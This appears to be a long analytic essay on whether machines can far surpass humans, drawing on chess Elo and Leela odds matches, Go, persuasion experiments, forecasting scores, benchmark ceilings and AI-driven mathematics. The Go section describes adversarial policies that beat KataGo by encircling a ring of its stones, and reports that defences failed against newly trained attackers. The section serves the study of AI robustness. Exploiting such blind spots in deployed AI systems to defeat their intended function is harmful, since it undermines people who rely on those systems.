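A commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, another LessWrong discussion, makes the same point about children. The commenter could have learned the symbol manipulations of Boolean logic in kindergarten without any idea what they were for. A child who forgot a rule couldn't have worked it out again and might not have noticed it was missing. Understanding an idea includes connecting it to other ideas and using it in new situations, but a person can execute a program without doing either.

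Deutsch's book quotes Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was alone. If we say, similarly, that the clerk and his paper together understand the proof, then the superintelligence is the whole room, and the clerk is one of its parts. Einstein's pencil helped him understand because the important results went back into his head, where he could reason with them further.

The Foresight Institute essay also uses the room to argue that there is a limit to how far better software can make up for slow hardware. Suppose the program keeps improving itself while the clerk works no faster. If the ratio of the program's intelligence, including its speed of thought, to the number of operations it gets per second could rise forever, a program run on paper could eventually think as fast as a person, which is clearly impossible. The ratio must therefore have a maximum, but the argument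 doesn't show how far below it the human brain is.

Deutsch's better reply to the clerk problem is that people could upgrade their brains instead of relying on paper. One commenter accepts that a gradually upgraded self might come to understand anything, but doubts that it could explain everything to the commenter's present self. Counting upgrades also makes the universality claim weaker than it seems. Deutsch thinks surgery could turn a chimpanzee into a creative thinker, but that wouldn't show that chimpanzees can already understand physics. Likewise, if someone could rebuild a human into a mind that understood everything, that wouldn't show that humans can already understand everything. The dispute is over Deutsch's belief that humans, unlike chimpanzees, need only more memory and speed.

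### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn argues in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* that humans can't understand everything. He calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts don't allow it to grasp that property or theory. Monkeys may be able to grasp things that rats can't, and we may be able to grasp things that monkeys can't, such as the property of being an electron. Because minds are products of biology, McGinn sees no reason to expect ours to be open to everything. His main candidate for something closed to us is the explanation of how the brain produces consciousness, which he thinks exists and involves nothing supernatural.

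McGinn imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives. It could never form the idea of an atom, so much of physics would be beyond its understanding, but it could still notice the events that physics explains and find them permanently puzzling. A mind may therefore be able to ask questions it can't answer. In a later note, *Interrogative Closure*, he adds that there may be questions we can't even ask.

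Evidence for closure is hard to find, since nobody can produce an example of an idea that no human can have. McGinn calls our long failure to explain consciousness "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive". People have given up too early before. In the seventeenth century, John Locke thought the true science of matter was forever beyond us, and McGinn accepts that Locke now looks mistaken.

Bafflement isn't good evidence of cognitive closure either. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) distinguishes having a true theory from feeling that one grasps it. Physicists use the equations of quantum mechanics to describe particles accurately, even if nobody can intuitively grasp how a particle could be in two places at once. Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn has shown, at most, that the true theory of consciousness would baffle us. To establish closure,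 he would have to show that the problem is beyond all possible future science.

This is a good reply to McGinn, but it doesn't help Deutsch much. If physicists can have a true theory that nobody grasps, a mind that did grasp it would understand something we can only calculate.

A superintelligence, if one existed, could provide better evidence. Suppose such a machine used a theory to make predictions that kept coming true, and spent years trying to teach the theory to able people. If a few learned it after one year and many more after five, the obstacle would be time. Closure would be the best explanation if none of them could apply the theory to a new problem, however much time and storage they had, while other machines with no more time or storage learned it easily.

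This is roughly how we judge that algebra is beyond dogs, although nobody has given a dog unlimited time. Yampolskiy thinks it entirely possible that a dog trained for thousands of years would learn to play decent chess.

### Finite minds

The universality claim assumes enough time and memory, but humans have limited amounts of both. Commenters in both LessWrong discussions object that a universal Turing machine has unlimited memory, so nothing finite is universal. Someone who lives eighty years and sleeps eight hours a night is awake for about 1.7 billion seconds. If the shortest statement of some theory ran to ten billion sentences, a person reading one sentence per second could not finish it in a lifetime.

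Such a theory could fit on paper, but a person can keep only a few items in mind at a time. People partly overcome this limit by combining ideas into larger concepts. If each new concept combines four simpler ones, a concept ten levels up contains about a million of the simplest ones (4¹⁰), and a mathematician can think about it as a single item. This is one of the best arguments for universality, but it works only for subjects that break into parts that make sense separately. Nobody knows whether every important truth can be divided this way.

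People also differ in what they manage to learn. A commenter on DragonGod's post asked whether the claim is true of someone with an IQ of 70, 80 or 90, and at what IQ it becomes true. If only some people are universal learners, and universality is all or nothing, then a tiny difference in ability must separate them from everyone else. If universality comes in degrees, some possible mind might have more of it than the cleverest human.

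Patel raised a similar objection with Deutsch. He cited a survey in which more than a fifth of Americans were at the lowest level of literacy, unable to do tasks such as totalling a bank deposit slip, and asked whether such people could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch answered that, brain damage aside, the obstacles are culture and motivation. He gave the example of an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn. Patel replied that the IQs of identical twins raised by different families correlate at about 0.8, which suggests an inborn cause. Deutsch said that the twins might share some unidentified trait that leads different parents to treat them alike.

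History supports Deutsch up to a point. When Harris asked him to imagine a world in which nobody could follow Turing's work, he replied that this described almost all of human existence. People had the same capacity we have, but their culture kept them from using it. Culture explains less convincingly why people with the same schooling differ so much, and attributing those differences to an unidentified trait explains very little.

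Differences between people don't refute universality, because they might only be differences in learning speed. A slow learner might need three hundred years to master what a quick one masters in three. Since nobody lives that long, we couldn't tell that slow learner from someone who could never learn it.

### When a difference in quantity is enough

Many of DragonGod's critics therefore think it matters little whether a machine's advantage is one of quantity or kind. One of them points out that a medieval lord watching someone make gunpowder would have had no idea what was going on, although both had the same kind of brain.

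Another commenter knows software engineering and linear algebra but almost nothing about chemistry, law or geology, and suggests that a machine could master all such fields and combine them. Since n fields contain n(n − 1)/2 pairs, a person expert in three fields can look for connections within 3 pairs, while a machine expert in a hundred can look within 4,950. Human experts can collaborate, but they first have to find each other and learn enough of each other's subjects to see a connection.

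DragonGod still doubts that such advantages would help much, because many useful kinds of thinking may take exponentially more time as problems grow. This argument is about how much computation thinking requires, and it would be equally strong if universality were false.

Deutsch would say people could add the same hardware to their brains and keep up. Perhaps they could, but the "way beyond" claim compares machines with humans as they are now. If people with upgraded brains far surpassed everyone alive today, that would be evidence for the claim.

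If universality is true, it rules out thoughts that no human could follow, however long they tried. But it doesn't rule out quality superintelligence as Bostrom defines it, because he requires only that a mind do things humans can't do in practice. In an afternoon, a machine might work through a chain of reasoning that would take the best mathematician a thousand years. The mathematician could follow any single step but would die before reaching the end. The machine could also remember the whole chain and run ten thousand copies of itself to extend it.

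## How far above humans are the machines that already beat them?

A careful child can already play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can play it better. Chess and Go left room for improvement on the best human play, and machines have now achieved some of that improvement. Match results give a rough idea of how far ahead the machines are.

### Chess ratings

Chess players compare their strength with the Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the higher-rated player's expected score per game is

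E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 400 points gives 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. A lead of 800 points gives 1 / (1 + 0.01), or about 0.99, so the weaker player can expect about one point from a hundred games.

Magnus Carlsen led the international chess federation's December 2026 rating list with 2804 points, twelve more than anyone else, according to Sportal.bg's *Каруана отново е номер 2 в света, преднината на Карлсен е нищожна* (2026). The program Stockfish had 3792 points on a May 2026 list from CCRL (2026), a group that tests chess programs against one another. If the two scales matched, the 988-point gap would mean that Carlsen could expect to draw about one game in 150 and lose the rest.

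Carlsen's rating and CCRL's ratings may not be on the same scale, because a rating only compares players within the same pool, and Carlsen doesn't play in CCRL's tournaments. Even the same program can have very different ratings on different lists. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, rates Stockfish 18 at 3829 in one variant of chess with shuffled starting positions and 4093 in another. Ratings also depend only on results, and according to CNRS News, you can win while playing poorly if your opponent plays even worse.

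More games between Carlsen and Stockfish wouldn't help much, since a match of a hundred games might not contain a single draw.

### Giving away a piece

A handicap makes the contest informative again. Strong players have long given weaker ones "odds" by removing one of their own pieces before the game. The developers of Leela Chess Zero, a free program that uses a neural network, have trained versions of it to play humans this way. The table gives some of the results.

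| Leela's missing piece | Opponent | Minutes each (plus seconds per move) | Leela's wins, draws, losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Aleksandr Lenderman | 15 (+10) | 14, 2, 2 |
| Knight | Awonder Liang | 3 (+2) | 6, 4, 0 |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 (+2) | 7, 5, 2 |
| Rook | grandmasters from the world's top 50 | 3 (+2) | 39, 11, 9 |
| Rook | 17 players with an average rating of 2166 | 90 (+30) | 18, 8, 5 |

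Lenderman, Liang and Nakamura are all grandmasters, the highest title in chess. The Lenderman match appears in Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) and Liang's games in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports that Nakamura, one of the top three players, had already lost 14–2 when Leela played without a knight. He expected Leela's playing without a rook to make more of a difference than it did.

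In a later challenge, Leela started each game without its queen, and its opponent started without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) offered $300 to the first strong titled player to finish ahead over thirty fast games. Several grandmasters tried, and only Jeffery Xiong succeeded, winning 20–14.

Humans do much better when they have time to think. Outside the three-minute games, Liang won one game against Leela, drew three and lost none. Another grandmaster, Joel Benjamin, played a slow eight-game match in which Leela started each game without a knight. According to a post quoted in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025), he led 4–3 with one game left, which guaranteed him at least a draw.

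The last two rows of the table come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), which puts Leela's strength without a rook at 2909 in the fast games and 2321 in the slow ones. It estimates that in slow chess Leela would be evenly matched with a player rated about 2400 if it gave up a rook and about 2600 if it gave up a knight, so Carlsen would be the favourite in either match. The estimates are rough, because most of the Jerusalem players were young and probably stronger than their ratings, and Leela was playing quickly and up to twelve games at once on a home computer.

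If both sides played perfectly, the side missing a rook would almost certainly lose. Leela wins anyway because it keeps the position complicated until its opponent makes mistakes. In Jerusalem, everyone who beat it with an extra rook played with at least 97% accuracy, as measured by Stockfish. These matches show how much a better player can gain from human experts' errors, but not how close Leela is to perfect play.

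### How much room is left in chess?

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who studies chess ratings, suggests a limit in University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025). He calls a player "top-class" if it can expect at least a quarter of a point per game against any possible opponent, including a perfect one. By the Elo formula, an opponent who takes the other three-quarters is stronger by

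400 × log₁₀(0.75 / 0.25) ≈ 191 points.

Regan finds it plausible that no player could ever be rated more than about 200 points above the best programs, such as Stockfish, when those programs have a couple of hours for a game and vary their moves a little. He therefore considers 3500 to 4000 a reasonable rating range for perfect play. That would put perfect play 700 to 1,200 points above Carlsen, and machines would already have closed most of that gap.

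A contributor to an online forum got much higher figures by extending the results of an experiment in which each extra half-move of search depth added about 66 points to a chess program's rating. If that gain continued to the end of a forty-move game, perfect play would be rated about 6,900. At 64 moves, the average for games between computers, the rating would be about 10,000. The experiment only went up to a depth of twenty half-moves, so most of either figure is extrapolation.

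Commenters on the forum raised a more basic problem, which is that "perfect play" could describe many different players. Suppose chess is a draw with best play, as most experts believe. A player who chose at random among the moves that preserve the draw would never lose, but it would play so aimlessly that Stockfish could probably draw with it easily. Its rating would be barely higher than its opponents'. Another perfect player might choose the moves its opponent was most likely to answer badly, and score far better.

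Regan's limit depends on Stockfish being able to compete with that second kind of player. Randomising its moves would make Stockfish harder to exploit, but Go gives some reason to doubt that this would be enough.

### Go and the amateur who beat the machine

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory. A weaker player can start with extra stones on the board. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champions Lee Sedol in 2016 and Ke Jie in 2017. In 2018, another program, Fine Art, beat Ke Jie even though he started with two extra stones. In 2019, Lee played two games with the same handicap against the program HanDol, winning one and losing one. Top professionals therefore seem to need about two or three stones for an even game. That margin is clear, but it is smaller than the handicaps good amateurs routinely take from professionals.

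Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues then found a way to beat such programs without playing Go well. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), they trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Its main strategy was to let KataGo build a large ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then slowly surround the ring. KataGo did not respond to the threat until it was too late to save the ring.

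The strategy is simple enough for people to learn. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, used it to win 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. A follow-up study, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), tested three defences, including training on the attack itself. Some stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

Ordinary amateurs beat the attacking program, the attacking program beats KataGo, and KataGo beats any amateur who doesn't know the trick. Elo ratings can't represent this cycle, because each player would need a higher rating than the one it beats.

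KataGo would still beat any professional who played normally, and that is what its rating measures. But average performance is a poor guide to the worst case. A flaw that opponents almost never exploit hardly matters to someone who wants a machine to win at Go, but it matters a great deal to someone who relies on a machine to resist deliberate attack. The researchers could also practise endlessly against a copy of KataGo that didn't learn from its defeats. Top human players presumably have blind spots too, but nobody can search for them in this way.

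### Persuasion

Persuasion, unlike chess and Go, has no fixed rules or clear winner. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on it, with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a human or an AI system without being told which, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a chat about an unrelated topic.

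The 56 human debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
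| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI systems shifted opinion by about 13 points, roughly one and a half times as far as the debaters did. In the first two experiments, no individual person's estimated effect exceeded the AI average. Forty-three debaters then returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations, but their results barely improved.

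In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI increased the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers increased it by 7 pence, although their firm had raised money for the charity for years.

Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. The limits also cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the groups, persuasion tended to rise with the number of claims, and inaccurate claims seemed to persuade people about as well as accurate ones.

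The AI was about as good as the best coached humans at choosing what to write in a short message, and far better at producing long ones. In Bostrom's terms, this looks more like an advantage in speed than in quality. It still matters in practice, because a campaign would have no reason to limit the AI's speed.

After a median of about ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The conversations were also between strangers and only by text, so a trusted friend or an experienced negotiator in the same room might do better than the debaters did. Unlike in chess, nobody has any idea how much better than this it is possible to be. The best possible persuader might shift people by 60 points in a fourteen-minute conversation, or by only 15.

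### Forecasting

In forecasting, we can say exactly what limits the best performance. Forecasters give each event a probability, and researchers often grade them with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published results from ForecastBench, its running contest between people and language models. Superforecasters, people with outstanding prediction records, scored 0.081, while the best language model scored 0.101 (lower is better). The gap may have closed since then, because AI has recently become much better at forecasting, according to Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today*.

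But even a machine far better than the superforecasters might not beat them by much. Let p be the best probability that anyone could give an event from the available information, and q the probability that a forecaster gives. The forecaster's expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

No forecaster can reduce the first term, because the event itself is unpredictable. Suppose p is 70% and a human says 60%. The human's expected score is 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22, and a perfect forecaster's is 0.21, which is only about 5% better. If the human had said 20%, the human's expected score would have been 0.46, more than twice the perfect forecaster's. Nobody knows how much of the superforecasters' 0.081 is avoidable, or therefore how much a better forecaster could improve on it.

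### When a test runs out of room

Most tests of AI are simpler than these. Researchers write a list of questions, record the correct answers and count how many a system gets right. Such a test can show that a machine has caught up with the people who wrote the questions, but not that it has gone far beyond them, because no score can be higher than 100%.

Suppose one machine gets one question in a hundred wrong and another gets one in ten thousand wrong, so the second errs a hundred times less often. On a test of a hundred questions, the first has a 37% chance of a perfect score (0.99¹⁰⁰) and the second has a 99% chance. More than a third of the time, both would get perfect scores and the test would show no difference between them.

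Errors in the answer key lower the ceiling further. By 2024, the best models scored around 90% on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, which made it nearly useless for comparing them. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Aryo Gema and colleagues rechecked a sample of its questions and estimated that about 6.5% contained errors. Some official answers were wrong, so a machine that answered those questions correctly would have lost marks.

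A test without an answer key can also limit how large a lead it can measure. In the persuasion experiments of 2026, the AI's lead over humans was 8.7 points among people who were initially fairly opposed to a proposal, but only 3.7 among those who were fairly favourable. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this is partly because people who already agree can't become much more favourable. The same AI's measured lead can therefore be large or small depending on whom it is trying to persuade.

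Regan met a similar limit in chess. He measures the quality of people's moves by comparing them with a program's choices, but the program in his analysis plays at a strength of only about 3100 to 3200. According to the University at Buffalo notes, his estimates above 3100 can't be distinguished from noise. When he extrapolated from his data to find the rating of a player who made no errors, one method gave 3193, well below today's programs, and another gave more than 5000.

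Handicaps are one way around the problem, since Leela's margin became visible once it gave away a piece. Another is to use problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. For example, anyone with a computer can multiply two large primes to confirm their product, even if nobody could have found the primes from the product alone. Unsolved problems in mathematics can also work when a computer can check the proof.

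Advice and judgement are harder to test like this. If a machine gave better political advice than any human could, human judges might not recognise that it was better, and might even mark it down for disagreeing with them.

### From one domain to intelligence in general

People had studied chess for centuries before computers overtook them, and the best players were still far below the best achievable play. This is good evidence against any general rule that human experts get close to the limit of what is possible. The argument from the brain's limits needed the premise that performance far above the human level is possible and that a machine can reach it, and chess supports that premise for one task.

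The inference from chess to everything else is much weaker, partly because the examples aren't a random sample. Machines tend to become superhuman first where success is easy to measure. Varoquaux (2025), in *AI super-intelligent to play Go, and math?*, explains that a program can learn Go from tens of millions of games against itself because each game is quick and has a clear result. Few problems outside games and mathematics allow so many quick trials. For example, a company can't practise a merger ten million times. Machines could therefore beat humans by a wide margin in games but only a narrow one elsewhere, either because there is less room to improve on human performance or because machines have no fast way to learn.

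Noahpinion suggests that there may be almost no room to surpass humans at the things they do best. The mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman when discussing mathematics but only fairly smart when discussing where to have lunch. Humans may have evolved close to the theoretical limit at finding patterns in very little data, and at the intuition and judgement that depend on this. On this view, AI is already superintelligent because it combines roughly human judgement with a computer's speed and memory, but its judgement might never get much better.

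The persuasion results fit this view quite well, since the AI's advantage disappeared when it had to write at human speed. But they only show what the models of 2025 and 2026 could do, not how persuasive the best possible short message would be. Noahpinion's other evidence is that chatbots don't feel much more "intelligent" to talk to than they used to, even though they have improved at mathematics and programming. This evidence is weak, because a human in casual conversation may not be able to notice much improvement beyond the human level.

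Stockfish can only play chess, but the AI systems in the persuasion experiments were general-purpose language models, including versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, which the researchers simply told to argue for a proposal. The same models also write software and answer medical questions. Their lead over human experts seems much smaller than Stockfish's, although changes in opinion are hard to compare with Elo points. Still, their lead is more relevant to the claim that one machine could surpass us in many fields.

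A general-purpose model could also use specialised programs. A language model that can run Stockfish plays chess as well as Stockfish does. With access to such programs, a model would far outperform an unaided human at chess and every other task for which a superhuman program exists. But a person with a laptop can run Stockfish too, so using these programs wouldn't put the model ahead of people who also have them.

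## What would a system that recreated all of mathematics, including the parts nobody pursued, show?

Mathematics is a convenient subject for imagining an intelligence far beyond ours, because mathematicians don't need a laboratory and anyone who can follow a proof can check it, whoever or whatever found it. The following scenario is hypothetical.

1. Engineers switch on a system that knows almost nothing. It has a formal language, some axioms and the rules for drawing conclusions from them, but it has never seen a textbook.
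2. Within a year, it rebuilds all the mathematics that humans know.
3. It then develops *untaken mathematics*, meaning the mathematics that humans could have developed but did not.

Most people who watched this happen would call the system far more intelligent than humans, at least at mathematics, without needing a definition of intelligence. They also wouldn't have to decide how much each task counts, because the system would be ahead on virtually every mathematical task. Known mathematics took a great many people thousands of years to develop, so the system would have outperformed humanity working together, not just the best individual.

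The system has to start from almost nothing, because a machine that had read every journal could repeat known mathematics without being able to produce any. The pseudonymous AI Alignment Forum writer tsvibt (2023) argues that a mind can learn a great deal from the minds around it, but if it becomes much more capable than all of them, it must have generated much of its understanding itself.

Recreating all of mathematics would show mastery of only one subject. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen thinks that even with a perfect theory of physics and unlimited computing power, we couldn't deduce that human bodies use DNA, because that depends on how evolution happened to go and has to be learned by observation. A system that knew all of mathematics would therefore still fall short of superintelligence unless it also excelled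 at subjects like medicine.

### How much is "all"?

No system could finish recreating all of mathematics, because there are infinitely many provable statements. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026) describes mathematics as a network that grows from the axioms. Each point is a provable statement, and each link is a rule that derives a new statement from earlier ones. For example, one rule derives B from A and "A implies B".

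Even a very dull rule makes the network explode. Start with k statements, join every pair of them with "and", then join every pair of the results, and so on. Ignoring small factors, the number of statements after j rounds is

k^(2^j).

With ten statements at the start, the seventh round produces 10¹²⁸, more than the roughly 10¹²⁰ operations the universe could have performed since it began. Nobody would want to read any of them, since they only repeat the original ten in different combinations. Barkeshli and colleagues call human mathematics a "small ribbon" within the whole network. They also expect humans to have new directions to explore however good machines become, because machines' computation is limited too.

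Producing theorems isn't the hard part. Suppose 50 symbols are enough to write any mathematical statement. A program that fits on a page could list every string of symbols in order of length, check whether each one is a valid proof, and print the conclusion if it is. Checking is routine, so the program would eventually print every theorem that follows from the axioms, yet nobody would call it intelligent.

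It would also be useless. With 50 symbols to choose from, there are 50¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁷⁰, strings of 100 symbols. If every operation in the history of the universe had checked one string, the search would have covered about one in 10⁵⁰ of them, and most interesting proofs are far longer than 100 symbols. *Mathematics in the Library of Babel*, a 2026 essay by the mathematician Daniel Litt, takes its name from a Jorge Luis Borges story about a library that contains every possible book, nearly all of them gibberish. A list of all theorems would similarly contain few worth reading, and a mathematician's skill lies in finding those few without going through the rest.

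The same difficulty affects a definition proposed by the Princeton computer scientist Sanjeev Arora. *The path to a superhuman AI mathematician* (Mols, 2025) reports that Arora asked an audience to imagine the set of all possible theorems, of which humans have proved only some. He would call an AI mathematician superhuman if it "can prove more theorems than humans have". Taken literally, this standard is far too easy to meet. Even if humans have proved a hundred million theorems, a program that proved a million sums per second, starting with 1 + 1 = 2, would overtake them in under two minutes. Arora presumably means theorems that mathematicians would care about, but then the definition depends on their interests.

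*Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, a forecast on an online forum, has a more useful definition because it limits both the machine's time and the problem's difficulty. Someone gives the machine a problem, and it returns a formal proof or disproof within a couple of hours if a human mathematician could have found an informal one in about ten years. If a mathematician works 2,000 hours a year, the machine does 20,000 hours of work in two hours, which makes it 10,000 times faster. One commenter objected that proofs may not be the main bottleneck. Some mathematicians find it harder to decide what to prove, and this definition leaves that decision to whoever poses the problem.

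We can repair the thought experiment by setting limits in the same way while still letting the machine choose the questions. In one version, with illustrative numbers, a system starts from axioms and rebuilds most of the mathematics known in 2026 in one year. In the following year, it develops as much valuable new mathematics as 100,000 mathematicians could have developed in 500 years by working on different questions. This output is finite but far beyond what humans could produce in the same time.

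### Is mathematics a game?

In *How good are humans at mathematics?* (2023), the programmer and researcher Jules Jacobs thinks machines are well suited to such a feat and that humans have set a low standard. Like MIRI, he points out that human brains did not evolve to do mathematics. Mathematics suits machines because, like chess, it has exact rules. In principle, a brute-force search would find a proof of any provable theorem, so a machine only needs enough intuition to make the search short.

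As with Pinker's search through possible theories, ruling out options at each step helps far more than searching faster. A proof of thirty steps with a hundred options at each has 10⁶⁰ possible sequences, but if intuition leaves only two options per step, a computer trying a million sequences per second could check them all in eighteen minutes. Jacobs wrote in 2023 that language models could not do mathematics, but he expected AI to surpass humans at it in the near future, and progress since then has supported his forecast.

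An essay in *Boston Review* describes a cruder argument circulating among mathematicians. The argument is that AI will "solve" mathematics because mathematics is a game like Go, which the program AlphaZero solved after people said AI never could. AlphaZero plays Go very well but not perfectly, so it didn't solve the game in the strict sense. More importantly, the rules of Go determine who has won, while the rules of logic determine only whether a proof is valid, not whether the theorem was worth proving. Mathematicians also regularly invent new kinds of object in the middle of a problem, whereas a move in Go never changes what the pieces are. Jacobs's argument is good when applied to finding proofs of statements that someone has already chosen.

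### From a description to a possibility

Being able to describe a system doesn't show that it could exist. Someone who had never heard of Euclid might imagine a machine that finds the largest prime number and not notice that such a machine is logically impossible. There is no largest prime. If you multiply together the primes on any finite list and add 1, the result leaves a remainder of 1 when you divide it by any prime on the list, so it must have a prime factor that the list leaves out.

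No system could complete the unlimited version of the thought experiment, because the task is endless. The limited version is safer, because humans started with no mathematics and produced everything in today's libraries, which proves that physical systems can do that much. It is doubtful that a system could do it as fast as the thought experiment supposes.

Figures from earlier in the discussion of physical limits allow a rough check. A hundred thousand mathematicians working for 500 years do as much thinking as a hundred thousand simulated mathematicians who run 500 times faster for one year. If matching one brain takes 10¹⁵ operations per second, which Carlsmith thought more likely than not to be enough, the simulation needs

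100,000 × 500 × 10¹⁵ = 5 × 10²²

operations per second. At the Landauer bound, 20 watts would pay for about 10²⁰, so the whole simulation would need only about 10 kilowatts. A real computer that used a million times as much energy would need 10 gigawatts, roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors. That would be enormously expensive, but the laws of physics don't forbid it.

This calculation assumes that a computer could do what a mathematician's brain does. It is essentially the sped-up Einstein example again, with more people, so it provides no independent evidence that a mind far beyond ours is physically possible. It is useful because it makes the "way beyond" claim specific enough for a sceptic to say which part could never happen.

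Examples can't fill the gap either. Nielsen points out that a path to catastrophe doesn't require superhuman intelligence if we can describe it in detail. Similarly, nobody can make the thought experiment more convincing by writing down the theorems the system would find, because those theorems would then be part of the mathematics people have pursued.

In *Will There Be a Superhuman AI Mathematician?*, Arora questions two common reasons for thinking such a machine impossible. The first is that foundational results, such as Gödel's theorem, rule it out. Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. This limit, like undecidability, applies to humans too and doesn't prevent a machine from getting much further than they do. The second reason is that AI depends on data humans created.

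Arora answers the worry about data by arguing that a machine can generate its own. He describes the method in the abstract of a later talk, Princeton University's *How could a Superhuman AI mathematician come about?* A system invents problems, attempts them, has a formal checker mark its answers and learns from the ones that pass. This can take a model past some of the points where its reasoning gets stuck, although Arora acknowledges that important hurdles remain. The journalist Margaret Harris (2025), in *Are we heading for a future of superintelligent AI mathematicians?*, reports that he also envisages AI systems that write papers, review them and publish them for other AI systems to read.

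*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes Minimo, a small system similar to the imagined one. Minimo starts with the axioms of a subject and a neural network with random settings, so it has no prior training on text. It generates conjectures and tries to prove them, aiming for ones that are difficult but within its reach. As it gets better at proving, the conjectures have to become harder. The method guarantees that even the earliest conjectures are grammatical, which avoids most of the gibberish that blind enumeration would produce. Minimo worked on elementary logic, arithmetic and group theory, so it is evidence that this process can start, but not that it would continue as far as modern mathematics.

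### Did humans miss anything important?

The last step of the thought experiment assumes that humans left valuable mathematics unexplored, which may be false. If the structure of mathematics forces mathematicians towards the same central ideas, the parts nobody pursued might be mostly dull, and a system that explored them would gain little.

Barkeshli and colleagues doubt that the course of mathematics was fixed in advance. They compare it with evolution, in which natural laws impose strong constraints but chance events settle much of what happens. On this view, a different history would have produced mathematics that only partly overlapped with ours.

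A result from 2026 suggests that people overlook good ideas. A set of whole numbers is *primitive* if no number in it divides another, as with 6, 10 and 15. The mathematician Paul Erdős studied sums over such sets in 1935. Output from the language model GPT-5.4 Pro suggested bounding these sums with Markov chains, which describe processes that move at random from one state to another. Specialists seem to have missed this method for about ninety years. Mathematicians developed the suggestion and used it to prove two conjectures from 1966, including the one now listed as Erdős problem #1196.

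Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key, is another example. Nielsen describes it as an entirely new phenomenon that had been hidden in existing ideas about computation. One of its best-known versions, from 1977, relies on a theorem that Leonhard Euler proved in the eighteenth century. Nobody thought of using the theorem this way for two hundred years, though without computers mathematicians had little reason to.

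These cases concern a method and an application close to what people already knew. They make it likely that more such methods and applications remain to be found. They are much weaker evidence that there are unnoticed branches of mathematics as rich as geometry or calculus, and the thought experiment is most impressive if such branches exist.

### What machines had proved by October 2026

François Charton, now at the AI company Axiom, began applying machine learning to mathematical problems in 2019. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), he and a handful of others first tested the techniques on problems with known solutions. By 2024, they were using AI to construct new objects, such as the best arrangements of points on a grid under certain conditions, and by 2026, AI systems were settling famous conjectures.

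In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the *unit-distance conjecture*. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n. A participant in an online discussion, *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*, says mathematicians have since improved the explanation of the proof and applied it to other cases. That is a good sign for the proof, because it is hard to extend an argument without going through it closely.

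The *Jacobian conjecture* was disproved in July after standing for 87 years, according to the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*. The conjecture concerns maps made of polynomials, such as the one that moves the point (x, y) to (x + y², y). Another polynomial map undoes this one by subtracting y² from the first coordinate. The *Jacobian determinant* measures how much a map stretches space near each point, and in this example it equals 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that whenever the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, some polynomial map undoes the original. Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced that the company's model Fable had found a counterexample by itself.

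A counterexample like this may be very hard to find, but anyone with algebra software can check it. They confirm that the determinant is constant and that the map sends two different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. Accepting the result therefore doesn't require trusting Anthropic. Terence Tao studied the counterexample and thought it "highly unlikely" that Fable had found it by brute force.

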